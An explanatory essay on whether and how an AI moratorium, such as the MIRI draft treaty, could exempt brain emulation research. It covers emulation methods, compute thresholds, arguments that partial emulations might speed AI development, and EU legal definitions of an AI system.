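# Separating Permitted Brain Emulation Research from Prohibited AI Development

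## What brain emulation is and how an AI moratorium would affect it

Brain emulation means building a computer model that matches a brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a stated level of detail. A whole brain emulation would cover the entire brain. Nobody has made one of a human or any other mammal, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. An AI moratorium is a halt, by law or treaty, on the development of more capable artificial intelligence. It could affect emulation research because researchers in the field train neural networks, often on the same chips that AI companies use, and because they hope to find out, among other things, how a brain learns. Some people who want a long halt on AI also want emulation research to continue, which would require a rule for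 distinguishing permitted work from prohibited work.

### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when their combined effect is strong enough. It passes signals to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse brain about 70 million, and an adult fruit fly brain about 140,000. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the synapses that connect them. Most connectomes give little information about how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell fires.

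Artificial neural networks resemble brains only loosely. Each is a mathematical function built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

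No engineer sets these numbers by hand. In training, a program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output lies from the target. This distance is the loss, L. The program then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. That backward calculation is backpropagation. Finally the program moves every parameter *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss,

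*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*,

where η is a small step size, and goes on to the next examples. Each addition or multiplication along the way is one floating-point operation. The total for the whole run, in FLOP, is the usual measure of how large a training run is.

### How researchers would make an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for models that give the right outputs for the right reasons. They contrast this with a mere simulation, such as a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would contain the memory or show that it was missing.

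Researchers begin work on an emulation, where possible, by recording the activity of a living animal's neurons with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when a cell is active. They have to do this first because the next step destroys the brain. They fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve the synapses. It also preserves molecular labels that identify types of cells and synapses.

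Software then aligns the images and traces each cell from one section to the next (segmentation), and people or other programs correct its errors (proofreading). Proofreading a large brain has looked prohibitively expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, now thinks that about $100 million and five years might be enough for both. He credits expansion microscopy, protein "barcodes" that make each neuron glow in a distinct colour, and PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool from Google Research.

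A connectome is still not a model of anything happening. For that, modellers give each neuron an equation. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, is

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I.

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and I is the current arriving through its synapses. Without input, V drifts back to V_rest. τ determines how quickly this happens, and R determines how much a given current changes V. When V crosses a threshold, the model neuron spikes, its voltage resets, and the spike travels to every neuron it connects to in the connectome. More detailed equations model individual ion channels or divide the cell into compartments.

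Some of the parameters in these equations can be measured in the brain itself, such as the number of synapses between two cells. But electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that govern a synapse's strength or a cell's excitability, so modellers must fit the remaining values by adjusting the model until its output matches a target, such as a recording from a live animal. Newer modelling software does this with automatic differentiation, a general technique that includes backpropagation. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a unique set of parameters, in which case two models can match the same recording but differ internally.

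The last steps are to run the model and compare it with the original. Researchers check its predictions against recordings they did not use to fit it, and against what happens when they activate or silence chosen neurons in a real animal. They may also connect the model to a simulated body and watch how the body moves. If the results don't match, they look for better data or a better equation.

By 2025 researchers had done this only in part, and only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that complete connectomes existed for a worm and a fruit fly, while the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The cost per reconstructed neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Recording lagged behind mapping, and no experiment had recorded more than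 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Models of the whole fly brain predicted the activity of some circuits, including those for feeding and grooming, but no model of any animal scored well on every dimension the report rated. Schons expects the first emulations of flies or larval fish within years and a human one probably within a few decades. The human forecast deserves less weight because it assumes that trends will continue across a gap of several orders of magnitude.

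### What a moratorium would restrict

The most useful concrete description of a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft sorts training runs by size.

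| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper threshold is a little below the computation used to train models near the frontier in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would also have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At their full rated speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with an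 undeclared cluster just under the hardware limit could therefore break the rules only very slowly.

Limits on computation would not stay effective for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a run of that size would not be monitored. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, and the wording of those clauses matters greatly for emulation.

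The two numerical limits would affect emulation differently. The FLOP thresholds count training, so they would apply to fitting a model, if the law treated that model as AI, but not to running it afterwards. The hardware limit is based on a cluster's capacity, whatever its owner runs on it. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and its web version gives figures as high as 10¹⁶. That whole range falls just within the limit. Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Schons estimates that even with the simplest model neurons, a mouse would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) and a human 20,000. In 2024 a group at Fudan University needed 14,000 GPUs to run a crude model with 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of natural speed. Any human-scale emulation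 would therefore run in a monitored facility, even if nobody trained it.

The draft's technical body could, however, authorise exceptions, or "carveouts", some of them for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, subject to a veto by the United States or China. The clause mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director considers safe. Emulation is not named, though it could qualify as one of those other activities.

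Another moratorium design would affect emulation by restricting which chips are made. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal for a pause of perhaps ten years, during which manufacturers would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The new chips would probably be unsuitable for a laboratory that fits brain models by backpropagation, even if its purpose were harmless.

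These are all still proposals. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and as of early December 2026 no binding pause on AI development was in force. President Trump rejected any global regulation restraining AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Washington and Beijing have pursued narrower aims. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of testing practices and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds an understanding about human involvement in military decisions. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September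 has no legal force, as Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* notes.

Any slowing of AI development so far has been voluntary. On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at the company continues, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for federal legislation because he considers voluntary measures insufficient. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a September bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI and a call for a US–Chinese treaty to pause AI, according to NDTV's *Pause AI* (2026).

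### Why spare emulation, and where the line is hard to draw

The case for exempting emulation from an AI moratorium starts with how the moratorium would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting theirs that include a record of years of success at alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Emulation might avoid part of that problem, because a mind copied from a human brain would presumably begin with human values, while an AI system has whatever goals its training produced. Zanichelli and colleagues list a similar hope among the motives for the field, along with basic science and testing treatments.

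Schons came to emulation for this reason but has since become less sure of it because AI is moving so fast. A long halt would weaken that doubt by giving emulation time to catch up, but it would not settle whether a copy made from incomplete data would keep the original's values.

An exemption for emulation is hard to draft because the best segmentation software relies on neural networks, which engineers train much as they train other AI systems. A ban on all such training would delay the mapping of large brains, or return the work to human proofreaders at a cost of billions of dollars. But an exemption for any network used on brain images could also permit improvements in machine vision that work just as well on other images.

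The intermediate models are also hard to classify. Well before anyone emulates a whole human brain, researchers will have partial emulations, such as a model of a piece of cortex with measured wiring and fitted values for everything else. If they fit those values by training the model to perform a task, the result is an artificial neural network with an unusual wiring diagram. It could be a step towards an emulation, a useful AI component, or both.

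Emulation researchers also have to investigate what learning rule the brain follows, because a brain changes its synapses with experience and Schons counts such changes among the things any viable emulation must include. One reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research is that an approach other than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might succeed with far less computation. The brain's learning rule might be such an approach, or it might do no better than backpropagation. If it does need far less computation, a dangerous training run might take less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to report it under the draft's present thresholds.

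## Whether partial emulations would speed up AI development

An exemption for emulation research would defeat the purpose of a moratorium if the research itself led to more capable AI. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people debate the risks of AI, the author argues that it probably would. (Remarks in the comments point to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI alignment, as the author.)

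The author would welcome a finished human emulation, because a person running on a computer could make themselves more intelligent and might then stop other AI systems from wiping out humanity, which the author otherwise expects. But the author argues that solving only some of the problems (between 5 and 95 percent, as an illustration) would be harmful, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish. The argument depends on four claims: partial emulations come before whole ones, they contain mechanisms useful for AI, AI developers will adopt those mechanisms, and the machine learning used to fill gaps in the emulations adds capability faster than it adds human likeness.

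### Partial emulations would come first

The author defines a partial emulation as anything that reproduces some aspect of what makes human brains powerful, together with the tools and knowledge for building it. A very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, even though it could not speak or learn.

A brain has many kinds of components, and researchers can model each of them more or less well. Some regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. The field has collected its data in stages, though a project could instead spend most of its life building a scanner and then collect all its data at once. Researchers have mapped a worm's nervous system, a fly's brain and a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and their models of these are still incomplete.

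One commenter sees this order as a safeguard, because a sensible team would emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a small primate, and would learn which biological details matter long before it ran anything as intelligent as a person. The author replies that somebody else could meanwhile take the mouse emulation, multiply its cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) and train the result. This reply is speculative, since nobody has shown that an enlarged mouse cortex would outperform an ordinary neural network. Both accept that partial emulations would come first, but they disagree about what someone could do with one.

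### What a partial emulation would contain

The author argues that if a partial emulation can't do anything powerful, the project still has a long way to go, and if it can, AI developers will want it. In the comments, the author adds that people who hope emulations will help humanity survive AI must believe an emulated person would have some important ability that AI systems lack. If they are right, the project will have got that ability working on a computer before the emulation is complete. This is a good argument against pursuing emulation for safety, but it is weaker against someone who wants a model of a mouse's visual system to study blindness.

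A project could try to leave out the dangerous part by modelling only fast electrical signals and keeping every synapse fixed. The author thinks such an emulation might match its original for a second or thirty seconds, but not for ten minutes, because it couldn't form memories or new concepts. It would be about as useful as a present language model. If that is right, a ban on learning in emulations would remove most of the risk, but also most of the value of a human emulation.

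Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, drew a different distinction in his 2023 post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. He thinks that the cortex and a few other regions run large, general learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits for inborn drives such as hunger and the need for company. A connectome is much more useful for understanding one of these kinds of region than the other.

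A map of an animal's cortex mostly records the values that *w* in the previous section's training formula had when the animal died. It gives only indirect evidence about the rule that changed *w* during the animal's life. Similarly, someone with the weights of a language model could run the model but would learn little from them about backpropagation. The drives are different because much of their circuitry is inborn, so researchers want to know the wiring itself. A commenter on the essay who defends Byrnes's position counts a few thousand small groups of neurons in this part of the brain and says that specialised laboratories characterise about ten a year. At that rate the work would take centuries.

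Byrnes wants researchers to understand the drives first and the learning algorithm much later. He fears that otherwise people will know how to build a brain-like AI but not how to give it anything like compassion.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five animals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose the animals for their contrasting social behaviour. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for instance, and tree shrews are highly territorial. According to their proposal, companies now train AI systems mainly on people's approval of what the systems do, which seems to leave any hidden goals untouched. Mammals have several, sometimes competing, reward signals that keep impulses in check. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammalian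 species, and comparing the five brains might show which circuits matter.

The proposal gives no example of a mapped circuit that has improved an AI system's motives, and Marblestone and Payne both have a professional interest in it. Marblestone co-founded the organisation that pioneered the type of institute they propose, and Payne runs one, E11 Bio, which develops cheaper methods of mapping brains.

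Their plan also illustrates the main difficulty with applying Byrnes's distinction. A map of a whole brain includes the cortex, and they would publish the whole map. The essay's author suspects that publication would make partial emulations significantly easier to build. The commenter answers that scientists have already written tens of thousands of papers about the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it in detail, so one more map would add little. This answer is plausible for a single map but weaker for a series of maps from animals at different stages of learning a task, because the differences between them would be evidence about how synapses change. A rule based on Byrnes's distinction would therefore have to account for the experiments that accompany a map as well as the region it covers.

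Byrnes's defence of mapping also doesn't extend to emulation as a whole. He expects anyone who understands a brain well enough to emulate it to know enough to build a brain-like AI, and he thinks somebody would probably build the AI first. The commenter who defends him agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation.

### What happens when training fills the gaps

When emulation researchers lack a measurement, they can train the model until it works. The author thinks this makes the model more capable without making it much more human, because only some of the ways to perform a function are human, and a training signal for usefulness is much easier to find than one for human likeness. A project might end up with a model that resembles a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges, because an artificial learning procedure has replaced the biological one.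 The original reason for trusting an emulation, that it copies a human mind, would no longer fully apply. The project would also have shown AI companies how to turn brain data into a working system.

How true this is depends on what the model is trained to do. If a team fits a model to recordings from an animal, each adjustment is meant to bring the model closer to that animal, though different models can often fit the same recordings. If the team trains the model to play a game, only the parts the team has measured and kept fixed constrain it to resemble the animal. The essay treats both as versions of the same problem, but its criticism is much stronger for the second.

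Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the need for either. Researchers can collect data on both structure and activity in small animals, so they could learn there how a cell's visible features predict its behaviour, then apply the relation to larger brains. One experiment on slices of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The author objects that this recovers only one electrical property, and that a complete emulation would also need the changes over minutes to days that underlie learning. Those changes are the hardest to measure because the best imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to observe the same synapse twice.

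### A project that only copies

If the danger lies in understanding how the brain works, perhaps a project could emulate a brain without gaining that understanding. A "copy only" project would extract no algorithms, write no compressed descriptions of how a region works and make no accurate models of small pieces. In the ideal case, it would record every atom of a brain and simulate them all. If the simulation failed, the project would dissolve and publish nothing.

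The author accepts that this is logically coherent but doesn't think it would work. A real team would have to test its methods on small pieces, build partial models of neurons and use machine learning where data were missing. The author admits to giving little argument for this, but notes that people who argue emulation is feasible usually propose a shortcut, and the shortcuts all involve understanding something. The commenter who defends Byrnes agrees for a different reason. He says that simulating individual transistors is so slow that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game *Pong* this way in real time. Neurons are more complicated than transistors, so an emulation would need to leave things out, and deciding what to leave out requires knowing what matters.

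Even a successful copying project would produce something that others could use. A machine that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and its operators can take their knowledge to other employers. Another commenter doubts that this would teach anyone much, because AI researchers can already read every internal value of a language model and still can't explain how it works. But a developer doesn't need an explanation to put a copied component into a larger system and train it. A copy-only rule would therefore have to restrict access to the scans and software as well as what the researchers try to learn. This is one reason for proposals to confine the work to a closed laboratory.

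### What neuroscience has contributed to AI

If AI developers were likely to use partial emulations, one might expect them to have made heavy use of neuroscience already. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo sceptical of emulation's usefulness, classifies twenty advances in machine learning by how much they owed to the study of brains.

| Debt to neuroscience | Advances |
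|---|---|
| Strong: a direct cause | The neural network itself (1958); convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak: a connection, but engineers or mathematicians might well have found it anyway | Temporal-difference learning (1988); recurrent networks (1990); experience replay (1992); rectified linear units (2011); attention (2014) |
| None | Network designs: LSTMs (1997), residual connections (2015), mixture of experts and transformers (both 2017). Training methods: backpropagation (1986), dropout (2012), the Adam optimiser (2014), batch normalisation (2015), reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022). Image generators: generative adversarial networks (2014), diffusion models (2020). Also word embeddings (2013) and scaling laws (2020) |

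Even the strong examples of neuroscience influencing AI are less direct than they look. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across every part of an image, much as many cells in the visual cortex detect the same simple feature in different places. But the network does this by using identical weights everywhere, and a brain has no obvious way to keep distant synapses identical. In temporal-difference learning, a program improves each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the next one. Richard Sutton developed the method from behavioural psychology and dynamic programming, a branch of mathematics. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way. The memo cites Samuel Gershman's 2024 argument that, in most of the standard examples, ideas flowed mainly from AI to neuroscience.

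Neuroscience and AI have also diverged. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb says of artificial neural networks that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI as a search for new routes to intelligence. Biological strategies could still make artificial networks more efficient, according to the article.

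The essay accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, and argues that this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced enough to offer much. That fits the record, but so does the simpler explanation that brains and computers are good at different things and engineers gain little from copying brains. The table can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has yet offered AI developers an accurate model of cortex that learns. It is evidence, though, against the idea that each new map of a brain will produce an AI advance.

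### The estimate that $100 million would bring AI forward by a day

An appendix to the memo uses this history to estimate how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if somebody spent an extra $100 million on emulation research. The memo's author describes the appendices as rough and says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of them.

Suppose that advanced AI is *T* years away and that neuroscience is responsible for a fraction *F* of the progress towards it. Neuroscience then accounts for *F* × *T* years of progress. If the world spends *N* dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, it will spend *N* × *T* before AI arrives, and an extra *I* dollars adds the fraction *I* / (*N* × *T*). Multiplying the two gives

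acceleration = *F* × *T* × *I* / (*N* × *T*) = *F* × *I* / *N* years.

*T* cancels, so it makes no difference to the result whether advanced AI is five years away or fifty.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress, *F* | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience, *I* / *N* | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
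| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The appendix labels the last line as days "per year of AI timeline", which can't be right if *T* cancels. The figures are totals.

The appendix sets *N* at $1–2 billion a year, but elsewhere it gives $2–4 billion for much the same research, and using that figure would roughly halve the result. The value of *F* is harder to defend. The memo credits neuroscience with about 20 percent of historical AI progress, on a generous count, but with nearer 5 percent over the last fifteen years and a negligible share over the last five. It also argues that AI companies would fund more neuroscience if it were more valuable to them than its share of the money suggests, since they spend $100–200 billion a year on research and development, about fifty times what the world spends on the relevant neuroscience. This second argument is weak because companies often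 decline to fund basic research whose results their competitors can use, and the memo itself acknowledges that AI companies have short time horizons.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes money spent on emulation helps AI only as much as money spent on average neuroscience. The essay argues that emulation is unusual because it aims directly at the mechanisms of intelligence. But even if emulation research were ten times as useful to AI as other neuroscience, the central estimate would rise only to about eight days.

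The average also does not show how the acceleration would happen. The highest value of *F* comes from supposing a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience discovers something AI needs, and that this brings AI forward by five years. In that case, $100 million is a tenth of one year's spending, and it would have about a 1 in 500 chance of bringing AI forward by five years and otherwise no effect. This averages four days, but a government that had adopted a moratorium to prevent a catastrophe would probably care more about the 1 in 500 chance. $100 million is also a small sum for the field. If the acceleration stayed proportional to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by about eleven weeks on the central figures and a year on the high ones.

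Finally, the estimate describes a world without a moratorium. A moratorium would stop much of the other AI research, so neuroscience would account for a larger share of the remaining progress. If it cut all other progress by nine-tenths and left neuroscience alone, *F* would rise from 3 percent to about 24 percent, and the central result would rise from under a day to about six days, which is still short. The appendix gives a good reason to doubt that modest funding for brain mapping would noticeably shorten a moratorium, but it doesn't rule out a rare discovery that would.

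### Neuromorphic systems, and how copying turns into borrowing

Neuromorphic systems borrow principles from brains without copying a particular brain. In most artificial networks, nearly every unit computes at every step, and the hardware spends much of its energy moving weights between memory and processor. Neuromorphic software uses model neurons that exchange spikes, like the integrate-and-fire neuron in the previous section, and a synapse does work only when a spike reaches it. Neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, build this into their circuits and store synaptic values close to the neurons that use them. They can run on very little power when few neurons are active at once. Today's large language models instead need constant multiplication of large tables of numbers, which GPUs do well.

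Emulation researchers have their own reasons to want such systems. A straightforward simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second. By the estimate in the memo's appendices, more than 99.9 percent of the updates accomplish nothing. If the software acts only when a spike arrives, one synapse requires about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The neurons themselves still need regular updates, and spikes have to travel between processors, so the memo's estimate for the whole simulation is a 10- to 50-fold reduction in computation. AI developers could also use this software, or a chip built to run it. Marblestone and Payne list energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and training in brain-inspired AI engineering among the benefits of their mapping project.

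A project can go from copying a brain to borrowing from it without anyone deciding that it should. A team might start with the measured wiring of a piece of cortex and adjust the unknown values until its model reproduces an animal's recorded activity. The team then notices that the model learns to recognise shapes from very few examples, and trains it further to see how good it can get, which changes some of the measured connections. A student finds that removing three cell types doesn't lower the score. Someone replaces the spiking neurons with simpler units that run faster on GPUs, and someone else connects a hundred copies. All that remains of the brain is a learning rule and a pattern of wiring, and the team has a new kind of AI system. The important change came when the team began keeping modifications because they improved performance, even if they made the model less like the animal.

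### Flourish

Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025, plans to draw on neuroscience from the start. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), relaying a Wired report, the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors include Alphabet's venture arm GV and Lux Capital. The founders are Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who worked on Internet Explorer and co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology lets people control devices from the wrist.

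Flourish wants to make AI models that use much less power than language models do. It plans to equip a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many neuroscientists regard as a repeated unit of computation. A Flourish neuroscientist quoted in the essay says the company wants data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor to run it. It is also developing a memory system that would reduce the data needed for training.

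These are all aims, and SiliconANGLE describes no working model, measured energy saving or finding about cortical columns. The brain may not have a single core algorithm, although Byrnes also thinks the cortex runs something close to one. The company's best-known comparison is that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. That is roughly the ratio of an H100's power consumption (about 700 watts) to a brain's (about 20 watts). But one such card doesn't do the work of a brain, so the ratio is weak evidence of how efficient an AI algorithm could become.

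Flourish is nevertheless good evidence for one of the essay's four claims. Investors have put half a billion dollars into taking mechanisms from brains for use in AI, and according to the essay's author, another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. The funding is weak evidence that the mechanisms will be worth taking, because investors often back projects that fail.

Flourish would also be a difficult case for an exemption. A laboratory that images cortical columns with electron microscopes looks much the same whether its owner wants to emulate a brain or improve a product. An exemption for connectomics based only on equipment and experiments would probably cover Flourish's laboratory, even if the moratorium prohibited the models the company planned to build from the results.

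### Why a method that needs few chips would weaken a compute cap

One commenter on the essay thinks the danger of partial emulations is mostly moot, because if AI research isn't banned, companies will make more capable systems anyway, and if it is, nobody will be allowed to use what emulation researchers discover. The author replies that a ban is hard to maintain because small-scale and theoretical research is hard to track. A discovery matters more during a moratorium if people can use it without the large clusters that inspectors watch.

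If present methods need *C* operations to reach some capability, a new method that is *g* times as efficient needs *C* / *g*. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the MIRI draft agreement would prohibit a run of that size. If *g* were a little over 3, inspectors could approve a run that produced an equally capable model. If *g* were 300, the run would take 10²² FLOP and would not have to be reported, and an undeclared cluster could finish it in about a week.

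If Flourish built a chip that performed the same operations with a tenth of the power, the FLOP thresholds would be as strict as before. They would weaken only if the company found a way for its systems to learn with fewer operations. Neuromorphic chips are a separate problem for the hardware limit. The draft measures clusters against H100s, but a chip that computes only in response to spikes works differently, so its operations per second are a poor guide to what it could learn.

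Continuous learning would make training compute even harder to count. A FLOP threshold assumes that a training run has a beginning and an end, but the training of a model that keeps learning on a consumer device has no obvious end. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed of a high-end consumer graphics card, one device would take about three years of constant use to reach 10²² FLOP. A million such devices that shared what they learned would together pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and an inspector would have to decide whether to count them as one run or a million.

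There is some reason to think AI could be trained with far less computation, because people learn a great deal with the brains they have. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, in a 2020 study the memo cites, is that a computer could match the brain's work with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, twenty years of growing up would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. This is below the draft's prohibition threshold, and an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could in principle perform that many operations in about fifteen months. The comparison is very rough, because Carlsmith's estimate is uncertain by orders of magnitude, real chips seldom run at full speed, and a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution produced over hundreds of millions of years. It also doesn't show how to write the program, but it suggests that thresholds based on today's algorithms could be too high for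 an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

A government could lower the thresholds, but only if it learned of the new method in time, and lower thresholds would require it to inspect more ordinary computer users. The alternative is to restrict the research that might find such a method, which is why some people want discoveries about the brain's learning rule kept secret. The commenter who defends Byrnes thinks any government is extremely unlikely to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results. The essay's author agrees that no government could stop such work forever, but thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma together could slow it considerably.

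## Legal tests for telling a brain emulation from an AI system

A working human brain emulation would count as AI under almost any definition in existing laws and draft treaties, because it would run on a computer, learn and make plans, and the drafters wanted to cover any system that does. These laws and treaties therefore offer no way to tell emulations from other AI systems, so the drafters of a moratorium would have to decide which AI systems to permit.

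### How the draft treaties define AI and training

The MIRI draft agreement dates from November 2025. A closely related, undated text, the book-site draft, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book-site draft is probably older, because the MIRI draft mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency" in one place. That looks like a leftover from the book-site draft, where a body called the ISIA does the work that the MIRI draft assigns to its technical body.

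The two drafts define AI in the same words. Under *Article II* of the book-site draft, AI is a "computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning", or one that acts in the physical, social or digital world. A human emulation would do all of this, and a fly emulation that steered a simulated body around obstacles would do some of it. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model of a few hundred neurons that only predicts their next spikes. Scher and colleagues adapted the wording from a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley and admit that it may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage developers to look for another route to superintelligence.

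Both drafts define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". In an emulation, the strength of a synapse is one such parameter. A laboratory that adjusts synapse strengths until its model matches a recording is therefore conducting a training run, whether it uses backpropagation or tries random values and keeps the best. Entering a value measured under a microscope is not training. Running a finished emulation is not training either, unless the emulation keeps learning.

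Fitting an emulation to recordings can take far more computation than running it. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, simulating one hour of a mouse brain's activity takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Backpropagation roughly triples that. If a team had to go through an hour of recordings 10,000 times, the total would be about 10²² FLOP, which is where monitoring starts under the MIRI draft agreement. The same procedure for a human brain, which has about a thousand times as many neurons, would take 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's upper limit. Both drafts also presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Without an exemption, this presumption would apply to a team fitting a human emulation, whatever its purpose.

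### The European definition

The drafters of a moratorium could borrow the definition of an AI system already in force in the European Union's AI Act, although the Act regulates AI products and doesn't halt their development. *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act but did not change this definition.

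The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, divide the definition into seven elements. An emulation would easily meet most of them. Living tissue counts as machine-based if it provides computing capacity, so a laboratory couldn't avoid the definition by growing its neurons in a dish. Keeping the strengths of the synapses fixed wouldn't avoid it either, because the ability to adapt is optional.

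Inference is the difficult element. The guidelines connect it to how people build a system, either through machine learning or by encoding knowledge for the system to reason from. They exclude software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". A connectome-constrained network trained to perform a task is clearly a product of machine learning. But if a laboratory measured every parameter of a brain and fitted none, the model would come from neither machine learning nor knowledge encoded by experts, and no person would have defined its rules. A lawyer could argue that such an emulation is not an AI system at all, although I doubt that argument would succeed if the emulation could talk.

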